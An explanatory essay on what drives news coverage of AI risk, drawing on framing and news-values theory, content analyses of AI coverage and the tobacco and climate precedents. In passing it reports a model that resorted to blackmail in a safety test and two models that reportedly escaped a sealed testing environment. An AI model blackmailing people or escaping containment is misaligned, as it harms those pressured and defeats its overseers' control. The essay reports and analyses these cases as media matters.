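# What shapes media coverage of AI risk: organised campaigns, journalists or audiences?

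## What is to be explained, and what are the rival explanations?

Media coverage of AI risk means news reports and commentary about harm that artificial intelligence (AI) might cause. These risks range from biased decisions about loans or jobs, lost work and misuse by criminals to existential risk, which is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. News organisations cover these risks unevenly. They sometimes report existential risk as an emergency, sometimes as hype, and often not at all.

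People disagree about what shapes coverage of AI risk, and the disagreement grew louder after September 2026, when a researcher made world news by resigning from the AI company Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, wrote that the technology industry had talked the press into doomsday stories with little basis in fact. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that the warning came when the American public had already turned against the industry's data centres. Both could be right, because Bode objects to what the stories told readers, while Lichtenberg asks why this warning spread so much further than earlier ones.

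### Five features of coverage

The word "coverage" can refer to any of five features of the news:

- Volume: how many stories appear, and how prominently outlets place them.
- Tone, which may be alarmed, calm, hopeful or mocking.
- Frame: the aspect of the issue that a story makes prominent, and so the problem, cause or remedy it suggests.
- Sourcing, or whom reporters quote. Company staff, academics, campaigners, officials and people whom AI has already harmed will give different accounts.
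- Accuracy, which depends on whether the claims are true and also on whether the story keeps the conditions attached to them.

A cause can change one of these without changing the others. If a newspaper dismisses its only science reporter, it may publish as many AI stories as before, in the same tone, but with more mistakes. If an AI company makes its chief executive freely available for interviews, sourcing will shift towards that company even if no story becomes less accurate.

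Much of the argument in the autumn of 2026 mixed complaints about different features of the coverage. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball complained mainly about sourcing, finding "remarkably" little interrogation of where the extinction claims came from. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objected to framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption, which in Lennard's view hides data centres and AI weapons. Linehan (2026), in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, found that readers were left short of answers, a problem that more stories would not necessarily fix. Evidence on any one of these complaints is of little use in judging the others. For example, finding that stories about extinction tripled in a month would not show whether reporters had got anything wrong.

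Tone is easier to count than frame, but the count can mislead. In content analysis, researchers code a sample of texts by fixed rules and count the results. The political communication scholar Robert Entman observed in *Framing* (1993) that coders often add up the positive and negative statements and infer the meaning of the coverage from the total, as though every statement carried equal weight. An article with ten reassuring sentences under a headline about extinction would score as reassuring, though few readers would take it that way.

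### From event to audience

In *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965), the Norwegian peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge gave an early and influential account of how events become news. They described a chain that runs from events in the world, through the perceptions of the news media, to the picture in a reader's head. It may have seven or eight links, including the reporter on the spot, several press agency offices, the editor and the person who lays out the page. They hypothesised that people in the chain select events with certain features (selection), then play up the features that made those events newsworthy (distortion), and that both happen again at every link (replication), so that a long chain distorts more than a short one.

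Replication can substantially change a story about AI without anyone telling a lie. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese article on who produces anxiety about AI, reports that in an Anthropic experiment a model resorted to blackmail in 96% of trials, after the researchers had deliberately closed off every legitimate way out. The company's report included those conditions, but headlines and short videos repeated the percentage without them.

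Galtung and Ruge were cautious about their theory, because they had not watched journalists at work and had no independent record of events against which to measure distortion. They tested instead how the features of events combined in four Norwegian newspapers' reports of crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. Their chain is still useful for organising the rival explanations of AI coverage, because each concerns a different point along it.

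The simplest explanation of growing coverage is that AI has changed and there is more to report. Lichtenberg mentions an episode of July 2026 in which two models made by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reportedly escaped a sealed testing environment. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing development. Editors would have reason to run that story without a publicist's involvement. But events cannot be the whole explanation, since Lichtenberg also counts at least four earlier warnings from prominent insiders that said much the same thing and reached far fewer people.

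Reporters seldom witness such events themselves. They hear of them from sources, and organised campaigns exert their influence mainly at this stage. An organised campaign is a planned and resourced effort by several people or bodies to change public discussion of an issue. Its most common tool is the information subsidy, which is ready-made material, such as a press release or an arranged interview, that makes a story cheaper to produce. The term comes from the communication scholar Oscar Gandy, whose *Beyond agenda setting information subsidies and public policy* (1982) describes how corporations, bureaucrats, politicians and consumer advocates use the media to influence policy on science, technology and social services. An AI company provides a subsidy when it gives a reporter early sight of a safety test, with charts and a researcher to interview. An advocacy group provides one when it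 offers a new opinion poll and a former employee who is willing to talk. In either case the outlet saves days of work, and the source influences which facts the story contains. A subsidy therefore shows that a source had influence over a story, but the story may still be accurate. Gandy's later article, *Toward a Political Economy of Framing*, notes that scholars have come to accept information subsidies as a way of assessing the relative power of participants in policymaking.

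How much a subsidy achieves depends on whether the reporter who receives it has the time and training to read a technical paper and restore the missing conditions or find a dissenting expert. A reporter with an hour to file usually cannot do this. On this explanation, the press misreports AI because reporters cannot check what they are told, whoever tells them. Ball describes the resulting habit of assuming that the people who build the technology must know best. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* adds a commercial reason, quoting the view that shallow or sensational technology stories take fewer resources to produce and often attract more readers, while the better work appears mostly in specialist publications. If that is right, a newsroom that invests in expertise spends more on stories that fewer people read.

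Editors then choose among the stories on offer, and they choose partly by news values, the features of an event that lead them to pick it over another. Galtung and Ruge listed twelve. Events are more likely to become news, they proposed, when they

- unfold at the pace at which the medium publishes;
- are large or intense enough to pass a threshold;
- have one clear meaning;
- are culturally close or relevant to the audience;
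- match what people expect or want;
- are nonetheless surprising or rare;
- continue a story already in the news;
- balance the mix of other items;
- involve powerful nations;
- involve powerful people;
- can be told as the acts of particular individuals;
- are negative.

The item about pace matters a good deal for AI. In Galtung and Ruge's illustration, the building of a dam goes unnoticed but its inauguration does not. *What Is News?* (Harcup and O'Neill, 2001), a later reassessment of the list, draws the same contrast between a murder and a long social trend. Eighteen months of steady improvement in what AI models can do is a trend of this kind, whereas a well-known scientist's resignation over it is an event, with a person, a conflict and the prospect of a bad outcome.

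Galtung and Ruge also suggested that an event could make up for weakness on one feature with strength on another. If an event needed any six of the twelve features to become news, 924 different combinations of six would qualify, and they thought this helped explain why the public does not notice the pattern. Hiring software that marks down older applicants by a few points involves nobody famous and has no dramatic moment, so it needs something else to make the news, perhaps a named victim with a lawsuit.

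The audience is the last link in the chain, but it also influences the earlier links. Galtung and Ruge expected that if a newspaper wants a mass circulation, people at each link will anticipate what the next link wants and shape the material to suit. An editor who expects readers to click on stories about catastrophe will ask reporters for them, and sources will learn to supply the material.

Coverage also affects its audience. The best-known such effect is agenda setting, in which news coverage influences which issues people consider important. McCombs and Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972). They asked 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not definitely decided how to vote, which problems the government should deal with. They then coded the political content of the newspapers, magazines and television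 news that served the town. The emphasis that major news items gave to the main issues correlated almost perfectly with the voters' judgements (+0.967). McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that such correlations do not prove agenda setting. Voters could have been following the candidates, whose emphasis the media partly reflected, and a study of a single period cannot rule out that editors were following their readers.

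Agenda setting would mean that after a month of front pages about AI causing extinction, more people name AI as a national problem, including people who think the extinction story is nonsense. The concept first concerned how much attention an issue gets. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes its later extension to the attributes of issues, meaning which sides of an issue people notice. This extension brought it close to the study of frames.

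Campaigners, journalists and audiences can all frame an issue. Entman defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable in a text, so as to promote a definition of the problem, a diagnosis of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. A reporter could frame a researcher's departure from an AI company as a sign of reckless racing, where the problem is loss of control, the cause is competition between companies and the remedy is a treaty. The reporter could also use the same facts in a story about hype, where the problem is a misled public, the cause is the industry's pursuit of investment and the remedy is to regulate the harms AI does today.

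Entman illustrates the power of such choices with an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Asked how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% of subjects preferred a programme that would save 200 for certain to a gamble with the same average result. When the researchers described the same programme as one in which 400 people would die, 22% preferred it. But Entman cautions that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence readers if it conflicts with what they already believe.

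Framing is therefore a cause of coverage as well as a feature of it. Entman locates frames in the communicator, the text, the receiver and the wider culture, and a frame established in the culture influences what reporters later treat as news. His example is the American debate before the Gulf War of 1991, in which leading politicians and the press argued over whether to go to war at once or try sanctions first. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait lay outside that frame. Reporters did not treat it as newsworthy, so it won few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. Ball similarly argues that the real dispute about AI concerns the framing, not the probabilities. Journalists may quote both an optimist and a pessimist without questioning the assumption that people in the industry are the right ones to ask.

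### Organised opposition in both directions

The organised campaign is the explanation that provokes the most anger, partly because people on opposite sides use it against each other. In one version, companies and their political allies suppress or ridicule concern about AI risk. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) alleges that industry insiders and political groups have promoted the online attacks on people who warn about AI. Johnston concedes that many well-funded groups are also working hard to publicise their message about AI risk.

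The opposite version is that AI safety advocates, the people and groups who press for more caution in AI development mainly because of catastrophic risks, manufacture alarm. Fortune (2025) reported a claim by David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had funded a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on managing AI's risks and realising its benefits. The computer scientist Andrew Ng makes a narrower complaint in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He says he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, but criticises organisations that survey the public to find which messages will turn people against AI.

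A hybrid explanation is that the companies themselves are the alarmists. Bode and Ball both hold a form of it. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects the three motives that critics usually suggest: advertising a product by calling it dangerously powerful, drawing attention away from present harms, and bringing about regulation that only large companies can survive. He points out that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. This is good evidence that the worry is sincere and extends well beyond the companies. It is weaker evidence about what shapes the news, because a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still hire publicists and choose when to talk about it.

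A sudden rise in coverage does not prove that anyone organised it, though accusers on every side tend to infer a campaign from its supposed results. *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?* (Welborn, 2026), an editorial reposted from the site Issues & Insights, argues that a story becomes a hot topic only when some person or organisation is behind it, and that the sudden panic over AI therefore "can't be organic". On Galtung and Ruge's account, coverage would jump without any orchestration, because editors ignore a slow development until a dramatic moment arrives and then keep the subject in the news because it is already there. Proving a campaign takes direct evidence of planning and money. Some exists, as Huxiu reports that groups on both sides of the regulation debate pay online creators to deliver their messages, but it remains to be shown that the spending changed what news organisations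 published.

### How the explanations combine

These explanations can all be true at once. Lichtenberg makes this point about two of them, public hostility to data centres and what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade starts more easily when the audience is already uneasy, and it then makes agreement look wider than it is. Cascades spread true claims as readily as false ones.

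The useful question is how much each cause contributes to each feature of coverage. Answering it requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without that supposed cause. Suppose an AI model misbehaves in a test, an advocacy group finds reporters a former employee to interview, few of those reporters can follow the technical paper, and readers share the most frightening version. Without the test, there would probably have been no story. Without the advocacy group, there might have been as many stories, with different people quoted in them. Better-trained reporters might have made the stories more accurate but changed little else. Dividing the credit into shares that add up to 100% would be a mistake because the causes depend on one another. The interview was worth arranging only because the model had misbehaved, and the test might have stayed in a technical appendix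 if nobody had called a reporter.

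## How do news media portray AI risk?

The main evidence of what news organisations have published about AI comes from content analyses. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* that mentioned AI in the headline or first paragraph. The articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, so the sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand on 40 variables, including whether each gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its drawbacks. Their agreement generally exceeded 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance.

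The newspapers mostly treated AI as an ordinary technology with faults. Benefits outweighed costs in 46% of the 208 articles, and the reverse was true in 37%. Vicsek and colleagues still describe the tone as cautious, because the newspapers seldom made grand promises for AI and more often dwelt on its failure to meet earlier promises, though most articles did neither. The most common complaint, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About a quarter mentioned problems of power and regulation, a quarter bias or inequality, and a fifth surveillance. Five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few raised a threat to human existence.

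Tone varied with the newspaper, and even more with whom the reporter quoted:

| Articles in the three dailies | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| *The Washington Post* (48) | 50% | 29% |
| *The New York Times* (60) | 43% | 38% |
| *The Wall Street Journal* (100) | 27% | 58% |
| Quoting only people with a stake in the product (52) | 21% | 71% |
| Quoting them and others (115) | 32% | 46% |
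| Quoting nobody with a stake (41) | 71% | 12% |

People with a stake include company staff and university researchers describing systems they built. The kind of story could explain both the choice of sources and the tone in the last three rows, so those rows don't prove that sources set the tone. A product launch brings in developers and invites praise, while a wrongful arrest does neither. Articles in which developers were the only sources are a better test. *The New York Times* stressed the drawbacks in 38% of these, with reporters adding their own criticism, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*. The number of articles is small, but the gap suggests that newsrooms differ in how much they accept from an interested source.

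Before ChatGPT, the three newspapers in this sample quoted activists in only eight articles, seven of which stressed costs. Activists may have influenced the papers in other ways.

### The longer record

Vicsek and colleagues also counted AI articles in the same dailies from 2010 to 2024. There were few until 2015. The number then climbed to a peak in 2019, fell, and rose sharply in 2023 after ChatGPT's release.

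Earlier researchers mostly found coverage to be favourable, with criticism growing. According to a summary in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of *The New York Times* and found rising concern about losing control of AI alongside hope for benefits such as better healthcare. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) examined five newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that reporters mentioned benefits more often than risks but described the risks more specifically. In *The News Framing of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used automated methods to analyse about 3,100 articles from two newspapers and two technology publications, and found that the discussion became more critical over the decade. A 2023 review by Brause and colleagues found that most studies described growing and largely positive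 coverage in which business had a leading voice, and that researchers had concentrated on Western newspapers.

In one of these earlier studies, Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested the complaint that the press is biased against AI. They had encountered a belief among AI researchers that journalists had frightened the public with images from the *Terminator* films. They ran Google's automated sentiment tool over news from 1956 to 2018 and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative. This is evidence against a general hostility in the press, but an average sentiment score would not reveal a small number of very alarming stories.

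Vicsek and colleagues cite two studies that found more emphasis on risk after ChatGPT's release than before, and a third that found coverage was still mostly positive. They add that most researchers analysed only headlines or extracts because there were so many articles.

The surge in AI coverage has since settled into a steady level. Simon (2026), in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets and found that about 10% of all stories from January 2025 to June 2026 mentioned AI. About 2% mentioned climate change, and only 0.05% mentioned both. A mention may be a single word in a report on share prices, so the 10% measures how familiar AI has become in the news but not how much coverage its risks receive.

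### Which harms make the news

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the broadest count of AI harms in news coverage. The researchers searched GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, for 41 AI-related keywords and found 1.2 million English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. They removed sites that were not national news outlets, outlets without a usable political rating, and articles they could not download, most often because of paywalls or dead links. That left 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified 16,312 that described at least one negative impact of AI, then summarised each impact and sorted the summaries into categories.

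| Kind of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as lost jobs, deception and election interference | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and effects on mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive or violent material | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction and loss of control | 7.2% |
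| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could fall into several categories. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risk. Allaham and colleagues conclude that journalists focused more on tangible, present harms than on the dangers of superintelligence that public figures talk about.

The 7.2% is a share of only the articles that mention some harm. It amounts to roughly 1,180 articles, or under 3% of all the AI articles the researchers collected. The ranking of fifth is out of six broad categories. The full scheme had twelve, but the researchers left out the other six, which included concentrations of power, because GPT-4o missed too many cases in them. Even among the categories they tested, GPT-4o plainly misclassified 155 of the 1,060 impacts that two of the researchers had coded by hand. Errors of that size could easily reverse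 the order of content safety and existential risk, but they could not close the gap between existential risk and lost jobs.

Existential risk's share of articles about harm was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and lowest in Africa. It was 6.7% in North America, home to most of the leading AI companies, which suggests that closeness to those companies is not what puts extinction in the news. Societal harms received the most coverage in every region, followed by legal harms. Allaham and colleagues suggest that outside forces, possibly the technology industry's influence and shared news values, may be pushing English-language media towards the same coverage, but their data cannot separate the effects of the two.

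*Artificial intelligence in the public debate* gives a different ranking for Spain. The study examined 2,705 texts from six Spanish newspapers between December 2022 and November 2023 and found 878 statements about specific risks. The two most frequent of its seven categories were risks to individuals and risks to civilisation and humanity. Both results may be right. The Spanish sample covers the first year after ChatGPT's release, when well-known AI researchers twice signed public warnings about the technology, and "civilisation and humanity" is a broader category than extinction. The Spanish study also counted statements, so an article with six sentences about the end of humanity could count six times as much as it would in the 27-country study.

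### Country and political leaning

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos compared coverage in six countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used the same news database and the same months as in their 27-country study, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmation. GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that described harm and sorted the harms into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that merges 56 earlier classifications. Its F1 score for these seven domains, which combines how many cases a classifier catches with how often its labels are right, was 0.90 out of 1, compared with 0.60 in the 27-country study.

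National differences were moderate. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 45% of the South African articles about harm, 37% of the American ones and 25% of the Israeli ones. Misuse by malicious actors was most common in Australia and Britain, at 39% and 38%, and least common in the United States, at 31%. Discrimination and toxic content received the most attention in Israel and South Africa. The differences were statistically significant in every domain except privacy and security. Allaham and colleagues tentatively connect the South African and Israeli figures to local politics, but say they lack the local expertise to explain national patterns.

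The comparison of left and right covers only the United States, with 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. The researchers took each outlet's leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. Among articles about harm, right-leaning outlets mentioned misuse more often than left-leaning ones (43% against 36%), and also discrimination or toxicity (36% against 25%). Left-leaning outlets mentioned socioeconomic and environmental harm more often (37% against 26%). Both mentioned misinformation about equally often (22% on the left and 21% on the right). Right-leaning outlets supplied under 6% of the articles, or about 460, so their percentages are less certain than those for the centre.

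Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets use the word "discrimination" for different things, so these figures don't necessarily show that conservative outlets worry more about it. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots favour the left and that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman, Porcha Woodruff, after a face-recognition error. The two sides also differed over misuse. Right-leaning outlets often meant governments or companies using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while left-leaning ones wrote about AI spreading extremist content and false claims of voter fraud.

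Coverage of safety failures also differed by political leaning, though without the partisan language. Articles on the left described systems that were unreliable or had weak safeguards, while articles on the right focused on dangerous capabilities and possible human extinction. Similarly, in the 27-country study, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of articles about harm and left-leaning outlets in 6.8%, a modest gap. The most striking regional figure was 23.1% for right-leaning outlets in Oceania, but these outlets made up a very small share of that region's sample. Still, there is no sign that the left-leaning press campaigned on extinction risk up to October 2024.

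Whether left- or right-leaning outlets are more negative about AI overall is a separate question. Vicsek and colleagues found the two liberal dailies more critical than *The Wall Street Journal*, and they cite other research in which left-leaning outlets were more critical in general. Allaham and colleagues' percentages cover only articles that mention harm, so they don't show which side is more negative overall.

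The most recent evidence for comparisons beyond politics comes from *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), which used language models to infer the moral of 12,924 English-language articles published since 2022 in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American stories were more cautionary than those elsewhere, and this caution was associated with a more negative tone in general. Part of the American alarm about AI may therefore come from a press that is negative about most things, rather than from AI itself or a campaign about it.

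### Who gets a voice

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), asked who interprets AI in the news, and how. They studied coverage in one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland, from 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022, less than two weeks before ChatGPT's release. Eleven coders identified 1,588 articles containing some interpretation of AI and recorded 6,841 interpretations, each with its speaker.

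Journalists supplied 62.6% of the interpretations, business figures 13.4%, scientists 11.5%, experts from outside science 6.3% and politicians 3.2%. Interest groups and ordinary citizens had a marginal share. Of the interpretations that didn't come from journalists, business figures supplied a little over a third and scientists just under a third.

The 62.6% attributed to journalists is some evidence against the view that outsiders determine what the press says, but it does not refute that view. A reporter may take an interpretation from a press release or a background briefing and present it as context without quoting anybody. Content analysis records who speaks in the published text, so establishing how far reporters rely on company material they do not cite requires other methods.

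The most common interpretation presented AI as practical progress, and the speaker was in favour more than three-quarters of the time. Under a tenth of all interpretations concerned ethical questions. Zai and colleagues put the most extreme views, which presented AI as either a cure for everything or humanity's downfall, in a category called "boon and bane". Apocalyptic views accounted for 277 of the 6,841 interpretations, or about 4%. They made up 13% of extreme statements by business figures and 44% of those by civil society, which here means citizens, interest groups and non-scientific experts. Before ChatGPT, business leaders quoted in these newspapers overwhelmingly promoted AI's benefits. If companies have become a source of apocalyptic warnings, as Bode and Ball argue, the change came after ChatGPT's release.

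The Spanish researchers' sample begins a few weeks after this one ends. They found that journalists, regulators and companies dominated the discussion of risk and that civil society remained under-represented.

Comparing how often coverage mentions AI's benefits and harms can miss an assumption behind both. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes research by João Magalhães and Rik Smit on *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. They found a recurring idea they call "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI is certain to transform society and only the direction is in doubt. They did not find systematic hype. They compare the coverage to theatre, in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over the outcome and journalists take part in the plot as well as reporting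 it. All three newspapers likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change.

Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of the large technology companies by treating AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more room to people who want to resist the technology. The judgement about whom this coverage serves needs separate support from the finding that it treats AI as inevitable, because enthusiasts, pessimists and campaigners who want strict regulation can all believe that AI is unstoppable. But the finding does point to a weakness in the other studies. Coders who ask only whether an article is positive or negative would score a hopeful article and a fearful one as opposites, even if neither considers that a society might decline to build the technology.

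### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how studies select articles. Zai and colleagues searched for "artificial intelligence" rather than "AI" because the abbreviation also matched things like authors' initials, so they missed articles that use only the abbreviation or name a product. Vicsek and colleagues kept only articles centrally about AI. Allaham and colleagues accepted any article containing one of their keywords, including those that mention AI in passing. Stricter rules leave fewer articles, with more about AI in each, so percentages calculated under different rules are not comparable.

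The outlets differ even more than the search terms. Vicsek and colleagues studied three prestigious newspapers that charge for access. Allaham and colleagues could download only 26% of the eligible articles for their 27-country study and 17.5% for their six-country study, and most of those were free to read. The most detailed reading of American press coverage and the largest count of it therefore have few articles in common. Neither covers television or social media, where many people hear about AI.

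The topic a researcher chooses can determine the tone they find. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026), from a Danish journalism institute, hand-coded 498 articles about AI in companies and found 47% positive and 32% neutral, which leaves about a fifth negative. Companies usually talk to reporters about AI when a project has gone well. Articles about deepfakes or school exams in the same outlets might have quite a different tone.

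Automated scoring of tone is another cause of disagreement. Zai and colleagues supply the best evidence, because they analysed their newspapers twice, once with human coders and once with a program that groups words into topics and assigns each topic a positive or negative sentiment. The two methods agreed fairly well on which subjects came up, but where the human coders found mostly favourable statements about progress and the economy, the program found mostly unfavourable ones. The program scores combinations of words without accounting for what the passage means, so it can rate a report that AI detects tumours earlier as negative because the report contains many words about disease and death.

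The discrepancy over speakers was even larger. A second program, which recognises names, attributed 32.8% of the voices to politicians, ten times the human coders' figure, and 14.6% to journalists, compared with the coders' 62.6%. It counted people who were the subject of a sentence even when the reporter wasn't conveying their views, and it missed most journalists because reporters rarely name themselves in their own articles. Zai and colleagues expect newer language models to overcome part of the problem. Results from Allaham and colleagues give this only limited support, since GPT-4o did well with seven broad headings in the six-country study but poorly with a longer, more detailed list in the 27-country study.

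Some researchers measure only headlines. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) applies an index of "AI anxiety", built by a team at the University of Málaga, to headlines in European and American newspapers. The index combines several measures into one score for how far a headline presents AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. Measuring headlines is reasonable because they are what most people see, but editors often make them more dramatic than the text. A headline index will therefore tend to show more anxiety than a study of whole articles, and it could rise because editors started writing headlines differently, even if the articles stayed the same.

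Finally, many studies treat "risk" as one thing. Articles about biased hiring software and articles about extinction both count as negative, though people who worry about one often dismiss the other. Even finer categories can combine very different risks. In the six-country study, 20% of American articles about harm mentioned "AI system safety, failures and limitations", a category that covers both a chatbot's weak guardrails and human extinction. The figure therefore doesn't show how often Americans read about existential risk. In the 27-country study, which has a separate category for existential risk, the North American figure is 6.7%. *Method, Mind, and Morality* mentions a scheme that sorts AI news into four narratives: existential risk, immediate societal risks, a balance of the two, and effective accelerationism, the view that AI development should go as fast as possible. Unlike a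 single negativity score, such a scheme would show whether one kind of worry grows at the expense of another.

Content analysis has limits that better categories would not remove. None of these studies checks whether the articles were correct. A newspaper could report a safety test's percentages correctly but omit the test conditions, and the coders would just record a risk. Counting articles also ignores prominence, since a paragraph on page 20 counts as much as a front-page story. The figures describe only what outlets published, so researchers need experiments to learn what readers took from it.

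A count also cannot show whether a risk received too much or too little attention, because that requires a standard from outside the news. In the six-country study, Allaham and colleagues try using the documents behind the MIT repository as that standard. Misuse ranked second in the news and third in the documents, 71% of which mentioned it. Misinformation ranked last of the seven risks in the documents, at 46%, but was more prominent in the news. The comparison shows that journalists and researchers have different priorities, but not whose are better, because the number of experts who list a danger is a poor guide to its size.

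### The missing months

Most of the detailed evidence is old by the standards of AI:

| Sample ends | Study | Coverage examined |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Vicsek and colleagues | Three US dailies |
| November 2022 | Zai and colleagues | Eight newspapers in four countries |
| September 2023 | University of Manchester | Three newspapers in three countries |
| November 2023 | *Artificial intelligence in the public debate* | Six Spanish newspapers |
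| October 2024 | Allaham and colleagues | Mainly free English-language outlets in 27 countries |
| October 2024 | Allaham and colleagues | Mainly free English-language outlets in six countries |
| December 2025 | Constructive Institute | Danish media on AI in companies |
| June 2026 | Simon | Mentions of AI in over 1,600 English-language outlets |

CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) draws on 6,006 articles published between January and June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. It reports that the media had moved from presenting AI as a productivity tool to presenting it as strategic infrastructure. CARMA sells media measurement and wrote the report partly for communications professionals, so its priorities differ from those of an academic study. If the shift is real, it suggests that coverage was becoming more political before the autumn, because infrastructure and military use concern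 governments more than office software does.

No published content analysis appears to cover the autumn of 2026. Piper and Pearman released their paper on 13 October, too early to cover more than the start of it. On 15 September, Brumfiel (2026), in *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*, told American public radio listeners that fears of AI wiping out humanity had surged over the past week. Later that month the American radio programme *On the Media* devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (WNYC Studios, 2026), to what it called a "feverish debate". These reports, like Linehan's column of 22 September, show that journalists were covering both extinction and the media's coverage of it. They do not show how many articles appeared, whom reporters quoted or whether other harms lost space as a result. The 7.2% share for existential risk comes from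 a sample that ended nearly two years earlier.

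## Have organised campaigns changed news coverage of other risks?

Counting AI stories cannot show whether anyone arranged for them to appear. The evidence on older controversies is better. Lawsuits forced American tobacco companies to hand over millions of internal documents, and climate researchers have compared newspaper articles with press releases and think-tank publications. These sources leave little doubt that organised campaigns took place, but it is harder to establish how much they changed the news.

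### The tobacco strategy

The best-known history is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In late 1953, after newspapers reported that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice, the heads of leading American tobacco companies met in New York and turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. The strategy that emerged had three steps:

1. Fund research. The companies created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee and announced it in advertisements in hundreds of newspapers. Much of the work it paid for concerned other possible causes of disease, and its existence let the industry say that scientists were still investigating.
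2. Supply dissenting experts. The committee's scientific director was Clarence Cook Little, a respected geneticist who had once led a national cancer charity. Scientists like Little could tell reporters that nobody had proved the link between smoking and cancer.
3. Ask reporters for balance. The industry's representatives told editors and publishers that fair journalism required both sides of the controversy.

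Tobacco companies funded research that kept credentialed doubters available for reporters to quote as a second side, so the companies never had to show that cigarettes were safe. One of them, Brown & Williamson, described doubt as "our product" in a 1969 internal memo.

The documents prove planning, money and intent, and most accusations of a media campaign have less evidence behind them. They are weaker evidence of the effect on coverage, because nobody knows what newspapers would have printed if the companies had stayed silent. Some doctors and statisticians had sincere doubts in the early 1950s, and a reporter looking for a second opinion might have found one without the industry's help. The industry kept paying for decades, so it presumably thought the strategy worked, but it could have been wrong about how much it influenced coverage.

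### False balance in climate coverage

The third step relies on false balance, which means giving two positions equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion is not evenly divided. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004), in *Balance as bias*, measured it in American reporting on climate change. They took every sixth news story about global warming that appeared between 1988 and 2002 in the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post* and *The New York Times*, which gave them 636 stories. Of these, 340 dealt with whether human activity was contributing to the warming:

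| How the story treated the human contribution | Share of 340 stories |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to human causes and to purely natural ones | 53% |
| Both views, with emphasis on human causes | 35% |
| Both views, with emphasis on doubt | 6% |
| Human causes only | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff compared these results with the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The 35% came closest to the scientists' position. Later writers sometimes apply the 53% to all climate stories of the period, but it amounts to about 179 of the 636 stories sampled.

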